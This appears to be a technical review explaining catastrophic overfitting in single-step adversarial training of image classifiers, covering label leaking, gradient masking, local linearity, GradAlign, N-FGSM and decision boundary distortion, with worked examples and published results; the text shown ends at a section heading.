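# Data-feature and decision-boundary explanations of catastrophic overfitting

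## What catastrophic overfitting is

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure in training a neural network to withstand small changes to its inputs that are designed to cause errors. The network trains on images altered by an attack that computes each change in a single step. For many epochs (passes through the training data) this works, and the network also withstands stronger attacks that take several steps. Then, often within one epoch, its accuracy against the stronger attacks collapses to almost zero, while it still classifies the images from the single-step attack correctly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the failure in *Fast is better than free*. It matters in practice because single-step training takes a fraction of the computation that multi-step training does, and because an ordinary training log doesn't show the failure.

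### Adversarial perturbations and the budget

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$ and returns a class. An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a change to those values, too small for a person to care about, that makes the classifier return the wrong class. Researchers limit the size of the change in advance, and most work on catastrophic overfitting requires $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than the budget $\varepsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ordinary image files store them in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to move up to eight steps in either direction.

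Changes this small do damage because their effects add up across many inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If all $n$ inputs move by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of their weight's sign, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the total rises by about 96$m$, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range.

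### Adversarial training

The usual defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $y$ the correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the data distribution, and $L$ the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that produces the highest loss on each image. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to make the loss low even under these perturbations.

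Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Practical methods use an approximate attack instead, so training is only as good as the approximation, and catastrophic overfitting occurs when that approximation fails.

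### One step or many

The cheapest approximation replaces the loss near $x$ by a straight-line function of the perturbation. Write $g = \nabla_x L$ for the gradient, which records how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Then

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

The budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately, so one can maximise each term on its own: set $\delta_i$ to $+\varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and to $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative. The result is

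$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

with a predicted rise in loss of $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It solves the linearised problem exactly. It also finds the true worst case for logistic regression, a classifier built on a single linear score: on one that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. For a deep network the answer is approximate, and it gets worse the more the gradient changes inside the budget.

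Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. It repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is a step usually smaller than $\varepsilon$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value that has left the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. That is a good reason to believe that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, and accuracy under PGD became the customary measure of robustness.

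PGD can still make a network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces the problem to PGD's fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. Its remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The paper tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, for all but two, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

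PGD training is slow because an attack with $N$ steps needs $N$ gradient computations for each batch of images, plus one more to update the weights. FGSM needs two in total, so an epoch of FGSM training takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs, while seven-step PGD needs eight. Wong and colleagues report timings that match this fourfold ratio, with 25 seconds per epoch for FGSM and 105 for seven-step PGD. More elaborate fast methods save less time. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports about two hours for a PGD run and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest fast methods that need only two passes through the network per batch.

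Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training as ineffective. Wong and colleagues revived it with a small change, a random starting point $\eta$ drawn uniformly from inside the budget:

$$\delta = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\left[\eta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\right]$$

Plain FGSM is the case $\eta = 0$, $\alpha = \varepsilon$. Their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 show a narrow margin between a robust network and a useless one. The last column gives accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

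| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, zero start, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | not listed | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Both failed runs classify more than 85% of clean images correctly. Anyone who checked only that number would have shipped them.

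### The signature of the collapse

One recent run makes a convenient example. Pan trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, and the network went on repelling FGSM. When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 25 batches, the fall turned out to be 75 batches wide. Clean accuracy moved the other way. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart it rose from 73% to 80%, while PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 44% to 11%. (Pan attributes the event to a drift of the weights that the training loss barely registers.)

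Accuracy under FGSM also rises a lot. In a similar run, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw PGD accuracy fall from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23 while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM had been finding perturbations nearly as harmful as PGD's. Afterwards, FGSM's perturbations had little effect on the network, although harmful ones of the same size existed for almost every image. The network was in effect training on clean images again, which probably explains much of the gain in clean accuracy.

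A multi-step attack with too few steps can fail to detect catastrophic overfitting. In Pan's run, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as PGD-10 accuracy collapsed. To count events consistently, Pan requires PGD-10 accuracy to fall by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, with FGSM accuracy still above 30%.

In catastrophic overfitting, the network fits the attack too closely. Overfitting ordinarily means that a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, but Wong and colleagues measured the drop to 0% on the training images themselves. Catastrophic overfitting also differs from robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images during long adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat the two as separate problems, and still saw slightly worse test robustness from longer training after they had prevented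 the sudden collapse.

### Robust and non-robust features

Several explanations of the collapse start from the kinds of pattern a network can learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supplied the vocabulary. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

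$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

Suppose that photographs of one class are brighter than a midpoint by 0.1 on average, and those of the other class are darker by 0.1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, about 0.03, can shift the average brightness by at most 0.03, which leaves a margin of 0.07, so brightness is a robust feature. Now suppose that each photograph also contains a faint checkerboard of strength 0.01, with the light and dark squares swapped between the classes. The checkerboard identifies the class perfectly on clean images, but an attacker can add the opposite checkerboard at strength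 0.03, leaving a pattern of strength 0.02 that indicates the wrong class. The checkerboard is therefore a useful but non-robust feature. With a budget of 1/255, it would count as robust, because the attacker could no longer reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that real photographs contain patterns of both kinds. In one experiment, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a normally trained network assigned it to some target class, and then labeled it as that class. The labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images still did well on the ordinary test set, so the perturbations must have carried patterns that predict the classes. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network used. A network trained normally on the rebuilt images was considerably robust.

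The theory is widely accepted, with some qualifications. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the rebuilding experiment and got a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They also argue that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network rather than features of the data. They built examples meant to fool one network but not separately trained copies of it. After random flips, crops and similar changes, about 86% of these returned to their original class, while 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the false one. In the normally trained networks they tested, attacks mostly exploited quirks at small budgets and non-robust features at larger ones. A feature-based explanation of catastrophic overfitting therefore rests on a real effect, but it cannot assume that every successful attack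 exploits features.

### Curvature

The other quantity that recurs in this literature is curvature, which measures how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the input moves. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $\partial^2 L/\partial x_i \partial x_j$ with respect to pixel values. A better approximation than the straight line is

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

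FGSM ignores the last term. The largest eigenvalue of $H$, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply, so the term can add at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\|\delta\|_2^2$ to the loss. For an FGSM perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, this bound is about $1.5\,\lambda_{\max}$. FGSM therefore ignores little when $\lambda_{\max}$ is small, but when it is large, a perturbation in a direction that can't be found from the gradient at $x$ may increase the loss much more.

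Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, so their scores are made of flat pieces joined at creases. Second derivatives are zero on each piece and miss the creases, so they are a poor measure of curvature for these networks. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) instead compares gradients at two points a finite distance apart, which detects bending on the scale that matters to an attacker. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) averages $\lambda_{\max}$ over 100 training images and tracks it through training.

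Adversarial training normally lowers the curvature of the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 4/255 and found 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After brief further training on adversarial examples, curvature had dropped sharply, and accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. Catastrophic overfitting reopens the gap between the two accuracies. The best-known explanation is that the loss stops being close to linear, so FGSM no longer works. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues object that this doesn't explain what makes the network so non-linear.

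### What an explanation has to cover

The collapse is abrupt and follows a long stretch of apparently healthy training. In Pan's three runs of plain FGSM, it occurred between epochs 19 and 21, and no statistic recorded once per epoch was a consistent warning sign. Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. A stronger one-step method that Pan tested collapsed in two of four runs that differed only in random seed.

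Catastrophic overfitting also depends on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training works up to 6/255 and the random-start version up to 9/255, with 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the random-start version already fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and at 6/255 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The threshold evidently depends on the data, and perhaps on training details. On ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse under plain FGSM at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the random-start version lost its robustness after three epochs and plain FGSM did not, which reverses the usual order, but they did not repeat this compute-heavy experiment over several seeds.

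Finally, more attack steps make the collapse rare. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, FGSM training ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, while ten-step PGD training reached 50.48%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues state that multi-step methods avoid the collapse if they use enough steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw two-step PGD training collapse, though at larger budgets than FGSM training did.

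## First explanations, 2016 to 2020

Researchers knew that one-step adversarial training can fail against multi-step attacks several years before Wong and colleagues named the sudden collapse "catastrophic overfitting". They first looked for the cause in the attack and the kind of perturbation it produces. By 2020 they had turned to the shape of the loss around each image.

### Label leaking

The first clue was that a network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, although a working attack should not make images easier to classify. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large image network, on ImageNet and replaced half the images in each batch with attacked versions. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images attacked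 at 8/255.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation depends on that label. Because a single gradient step is a simple, predictable operation, a network can learn to recognise its results, which give it a hint about the image's class. In their definition, a label has leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but misclassifies it when the attack did not.

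The effect disappeared when they switched to a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label and moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Under that attack, accuracy at 8/255 was 73.4%, compared with 77.3% on clean images. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, whose perturbations are presumably more varied.

Label leaking can't fully explain the lack of robustness, though. Training with the least-likely-class attack produced no leaking, but the resulting network was only 3.0% accurate under a multi-step version of that attack at 8/255, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training.

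*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* attributes the leak to the true label, and a paper from the following year casts some doubt on this. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to true labels. It suggests that, at small budgets, a step in the attack's direction slightly lowers the loss, so the attack helps the network. (Work from 2023 onwards returned to the idea that perturbations carry label information.)

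### Gradient masking and the degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined the network from the least-likely-class experiment and proposed a more general explanation. One-step training replaces the worst-case loss with the loss at a single point $x_1$, which the attack computes from the network's own gradient. A sufficiently flexible network can make that loss small in two ways. It can become robust, so that

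$$L(\theta, x_1, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0,$$

or it can make the attack fail, so that

$$L(\theta, x_1, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Tramèr and colleagues called the second solution a degenerate minimum. It exists because the same weights determine both the classifier and the attack on it. If the loss bends sharply close to each image, the gradient there can no longer be used to find harmful perturbations. This is a form of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although harmful perturbations still exist. They compared this solution to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

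Their measurements fit this description. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained network. The cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient had become uninformative but had not vanished, since its average length was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10).

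Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. Inception v4, a related network, had an error rate of 39.2% under perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v3, and 31.1% under those computed on the adversarially trained version. If training had only made the network resistant to strong perturbations, its perturbations should have stayed strong against a network without that training.

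A small random step before the gradient computation exposed the problem. It moved the attack out of the sharply curved region around the image and raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so starting with a step along the gradient at the image worked less well than starting with a random step.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding perturbations computed on other, fixed networks to the training data, since the network in training could not influence them. This improved resistance to attacks transferred from other networks but did not protect against direct multi-step attacks.

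Those measurements came from finished networks. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, tracked how masking developed while they trained a WideResNet-28-10 (a wider and deeper relative of ResNet-18) with FGSM on CIFAR-10. After 4,000 iterations, FGSM and PGD produced similar losses at 8/255, but after 60,000, PGD's loss was far higher. The network's outputs for FGSM and multi-step examples began to diverge after roughly 8,000 iterations. The finished network's loss no longer rose steadily with the size of the FGSM perturbation, whereas it did after PGD training. Later work on distorted decision boundaries started from a similar irregularity.

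### The corner conjecture

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations are too similar. The allowed perturbations of an image form a cube with one dimension per pixel value, and FGSM from a zero start nearly always lands on a corner, where every value has moved by the full budget. They conjectured that a network trained on corners becomes robust there but stays vulnerable inside the cube. On this view, a random start helps because it spreads the training examples through the cube.

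They supported this explanation with several observations. Training collapsed when it used a random start followed by a step of $2\varepsilon$. This combination always ends on a corner of the cube, because the step is long enough to carry every pixel value to the edge of the budget from anywhere inside it. PGD's perturbations also tended to lie further inside the cube for collapsed networks than for robust ones.

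The conjecture would also account for an earlier failure. Tramèr and colleagues had trained a model with their random-step attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It was over 90% accurate against that attack but only 18.0% accurate against PGD. Their random step moved each pixel value by a fixed amount, which limited the possible perturbations to a few values per pixel. Wong and colleagues compared this scheme with their own over ten random seeds at a budget of 0.3. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with the earlier scheme, with a standard deviation of 36 points, and 86.21% with theirs, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Drawing the start uniformly from the cube accounted for most of the gain.

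Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the conjecture that training on corners causes the collapse. They used ten-step PGD at 8/255 but moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the cube, so the network trained only on corners. It did not collapse. Its robust accuracy averaged 50.64% over five seeds, within 0.2 points of ordinary PGD training.

The result shows that training only on corners is not sufficient to cause catastrophic overfitting. A network trained this way can become robust throughout the cube, provided that the attack picks harmful corners. The observation about interior perturbations still holds, but it describes the network after its robustness has collapsed.

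### Loss of local linearity

If the choice of corner matters, the next question is when one gradient is enough to choose well. That depends on how little the gradient changes within the budget, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured with a quantity they called gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right].$$

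Here $\eta$ is random noise drawn uniformly from the budget. The cosine is 1 if the gradients at the image and the nearby point have the same direction, and 0 if they are perpendicular. In their ResNet-18, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch in which PGD accuracy collapsed. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time.

To see what changed inside a network, they reproduced the collapse in a much smaller one. It had a single convolutional layer with four filters, followed by ReLU units and a final layer of weights. Each filter was a 3 × 3 grid of weights per colour channel that slid across the image. They trained the network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6. One of the filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels. That filter and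 its outgoing weights then grew much larger than the rest.

A Laplace filter gives a small response on smooth parts of an image, where neighbouring pixels nearly cancel. Random noise differs from pixel to pixel, so the filter amplifies it. In the collapsed network, the filter's output on a clean image was mostly below zero, so the ReLU units set most of it to zero. Adding faint noise made nearly half the outputs positive. A ReLU unit passes a gradient back only when its input is positive, so the noise changed which parts of the image contributed to the gradient.

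A small calculation shows how strongly this affects alignment. Consider a network with one filter whose outgoing weights all have the same size. If the filter is on at a set $A$ of positions in the clean image and a set $B$ in the noisy one, the cosine between the two gradients is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}.$$

If 2 of 100 positions are on in the clean image, and noise keeps those 2 on and turns on 48 more, the cosine is $2/\sqrt{2\times 50} = 0.2$, even though no weight has changed.

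When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the responsible filter to zero, the small network's gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. This intervention is better causal evidence than a correlation. The result also shows that catastrophic overfitting does not require a deep or heavily overparameterized network. However, they could not identify individual filters responsible in deep networks, so the mechanism may be specific to the small network.

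They also explained why FGSM training works at first. For a one-layer network with random initial weights and very many filters and image patches, they proved that gradient alignment is at least 0.5, and close to 1 at realistic perturbation sizes. In their ResNet-18, alignment started at 0.85. The usual random initialisation thus gives FGSM a nearly linear loss, but this linearity is lost later in training.

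### GradAlign

If loss of linearity makes FGSM fail, then preserving linearity should prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty to FGSM training, which they named GradAlign:

$$\Omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[1-\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right].$$

Training then minimises the loss on FGSM examples plus $\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, plain FGSM and the random-start version both ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, while FGSM with GradAlign reached 28.88% and ten-step PGD training reached 33.24%. GradAlign runs did not collapse at 32/255 either, although their clean accuracy was only 23%. Some GradAlign runs did collapse when $\lambda$ was too small.

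The penalty keeps the one-step attack reliable but does not make a network robust by itself. Without FGSM examples in the loss, it brought no significant gain.

Other ways of controlling the gradient gave similar but weaker results. Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined FGSM training with the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which also prevented the collapse and gave 25.38% at 16/255. A penalty on gradient length worked at 8/255 but averaged 13.64% at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so keeping the gradient short evidently matters less than keeping its direction stable.

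Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM, so it loses much of the speed that made one-step training attractive. It is slower because the penalty contains gradients, and each weight update has to differentiate through them.

### Why random starts help

The failure of the corner conjecture left the benefit of random starts without an explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that a random start simply makes perturbations smaller. A pixel value that starts near one edge of the budget may end somewhere in the middle, and one that overshoots the other edge returns to it. For $d$ pixel values and a step size $\alpha$ between 0 and $2\varepsilon$, they calculated the average squared length of the resulting perturbation:

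$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right).$$

The bracket equals $0.79\varepsilon^2$ at the step size Wong and colleagues recommended, $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$. A typical pixel value therefore moves by about $0.89\varepsilon$, or 7/255 when the budget is 8/255. The error of a straight-line approximation grows roughly with the squared length of the perturbation, so it is about a fifth smaller than if every pixel value moved by the full $\varepsilon$. At $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$ the bracket equals $\varepsilon^2$ and the error is no longer reduced, which agrees with the collapse at that step size.

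This account implies that randomness is unnecessary. To check, they trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255, and got 45.35% robust accuracy at 8/255. The random-start version got 45.60%, and plain FGSM with the full step 36.35%. (They stopped all three before any collapse.)

Random starts also seem to delay collapse more than they prevent it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes a different explanation, that random starts help a network recover after it has begun to collapse. Its supporting experiment used plain FGSM but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network lost and regained its robustness several times and ended up robust, while ordinary random-start training collapsed after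 about 15,000 batches. Collapse is evidently reversible if training switches to better attacks soon enough, but the experiment does not rule out that random starts also help by making perturbations smaller.

### Larger perturbations without a collapse

The idea that random starts work by shrinking perturbations ran into trouble in 2022. De Jorge and colleagues treated noise as a change to the training image, made before the attack, and introduced a method called N-FGSM:

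$$x' = x+\eta+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right).$$

N-FGSM draws each value of the noise $\eta$ uniformly from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$ and never clips the result back to the budget, so a pixel value can change by up to $3\varepsilon$. If the sign of the gradient is independent of the noise, the average squared change per value is $\tfrac{4}{3}\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon^2$, which corresponds to a typical change of $1.53\varepsilon$. The shrinking argument implies that N-FGSM should collapse sooner than plain FGSM.

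It did not. The table gives each method's typical change per pixel value and the accuracy that de Jorge and colleagues measured under 50-step PGD for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Typical change | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 1.00ε | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 0.89ε | 46.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 1.00ε | 48.1% | 26.6% |
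| N-FGSM | 1.53ε | 48.1% | 27.7% |

N-FGSM matched GradAlign at about a third of the cost. (The random-start version's success at 8/255 depends on the network: in a WideResNet-28-10, its accuracy there was 0.0%.)

Further runs separated the effect of noise from that of perturbation size. Without noise, training collapsed even with large attack steps. With noise of up to $\varepsilon$ and an attack step of $1.25\varepsilon$, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 49.68%. Raising the step to $1.5\varepsilon$ with the same noise reduced it to zero. The noise has to grow with the attack step, so the length of the whole perturbation predicts collapse poorly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were probably right that a shorter FGSM step delays collapse, as their 7/255 experiment shows, but wrong to conclude that noise matters only because it shortens the perturbation.

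The broader claim about linearity still held. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss around images stayed smooth after N-FGSM training, much as it does with GradAlign, and suggested that strong noise implicitly regularises it. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) arrived at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign until only the input noise remained. Based on its tests, the paper attributes the benefit to improved local linearity rather than to more varied training images.

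These results did not explain why training makes the loss non-linear. In principle, the degenerate minimum offers a low training loss from the first epoch and at any budget, so its existence doesn't explain why a run stays robust for twenty epochs and then loses that robustness. The data also matter. At 4/255, de Jorge and colleagues' plain FGSM runs kept 67.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 13.6% on SVHN with the same kind of network, although ten-step PGD training on SVHN reached 74.8%. Linearity alone does not explain what in the SVHN images makes a network become non-linear so much sooner.

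## Distorted decision boundaries, 2020 to 2021

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, proposed that the collapse comes from the distance FGSM moves each image. That distance is always the full budget, so the network trains on the far end of a line and never on the points between the image and that end. It can learn to classify the end correctly while it misclassifies points on the way there. They called this state decision boundary distortion. (The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the network's answer changes from one class to another.)

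### A misclassified pocket

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the distance from the image along the FGSM direction, in units of 1/255, with a budget of 8. Let $s(t)$ be the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so the network is right wherever $s(t)$ is positive. Suppose $s(t) = 3 - t/2$ at first. Then $s(0) = 3$ and $s(8) = -1$, so the attack works, and training raises $s(8)$.

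The network could raise it by making the line less steep. With $s(t) = 3 - t/4$, the score is 1 at the full step and higher everywhere before it, so no point on the line fools the network. But the network could also bend the line:

$$s(t) = 3 - 2t + \tfrac{1}{4}t^2 .$$

Now the score is 3 at both ends but −1 at $t = 4$, and the network misclassifies every point between $t = 2$ and $t = 6$. The training loss depends only on the full step, where the bent curve scores 3 and the straight line scores 1, so the bent curve has a lower loss despite the pocket of misclassified points.

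FGSM jumps over the pocket. The slope at the image is −2, so the attack still moves in the same direction, but it lands at $t = 8$, where it does no harm. PGD with a step size of 2 moves to $t = 2$ and then to $t = 4$, where it stays because the slope is zero. The slope at the image is also four times as steep as at the start, because the score now falls below zero within a shorter distance.

Kim and colleagues plotted the same sequence for a photograph of a dog. Before the collapse, the network classified the FGSM version correctly. After the network trained on that batch, a small misclassified interval appeared between the photograph and the FGSM version, and it grew as training continued.

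### Measuring distortion

To find out how common such pockets are, Kim and colleagues defined two sets of images. $S_N$ contains those that the network classifies correctly both without a perturbation and at the full FGSM step. $S_D$ contains those that it misclassifies at some fraction $k$ of the step:

$$S_D = \{x : f(x + k\,\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)) \ne y \ \text{for some}\ 0<k<1\}, \qquad d = \frac{|S_D \cap S_N|}{|S_N|}.$$

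The distortion $d$ is the share of $S_N$ that also belongs to $S_D$. They estimated it by testing 100 points on each line, which could miss only very narrow pockets.

Take six made-up images, each tested at five points:

| Image | No step | Quarter | Half | Three quarters | Full step | In $S_N$ | In $S_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right | yes | no |
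| B | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | yes | yes |
| C | right | right | wrong | right | right | yes | yes |
| D | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | no | yes |
| E | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | no | yes |
| F | right | right | right | right | right | yes | no |

$S_N$ contains A, B, C and F, and two of these four have a pocket, so $d = 50\%$. D doesn't count because FGSM fools the network in the ordinary way. E doesn't count because the network misclassified the clean image and the perturbation happened to correct the error. Accuracy under FGSM is five out of six, but at most two images, A and F, can be robust.

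The same reasoning gives a general limit. A robust image must belong to $S_N$ and not to $S_D$, so among $n$ images

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{|S_N|}{n}\,(1-d).$$

High distortion therefore guarantees low robust accuracy, whatever caused it.

### The CIFAR-10 runs

Kim and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs at 8/255 with random-start FGSM. The final collapse began at batch 240 of epoch 71, when accuracy under seven-step PGD started to fall quickly while FGSM accuracy and distortion rose. PGD's perturbations became smaller on average, as expected if the harmful points had moved closer to the images. The squared norm of the gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier level, which matches the steeper slope in the one-dimensional example.

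Distortion first appeared at epoch 22 of the run, and PGD accuracy dropped at the same time. Around epoch 45 the distortion disappeared and the network recovered its robustness without intervention. After about epoch 72 the network collapsed a second time, and both problems returned and persisted.

They also trained networks with two-step PGD and with TRADES, a multi-step method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Distortion stayed at zero throughout, and accuracy under seven-step PGD on the training images approached 100%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because neither network collapsed at this budget, and the limit above means a network with almost perfect robust accuracy must have almost no distortion.

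Images like E in the table were common in the collapsed network. It classified 84.5% of clean test images correctly, but 95.1% of FGSM images. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the images it already classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from mistakes that the perturbation corrected. Distortion leaves these images out, so it does not measure everything that changes in a collapse.

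### The fixed-step argument and a remedy

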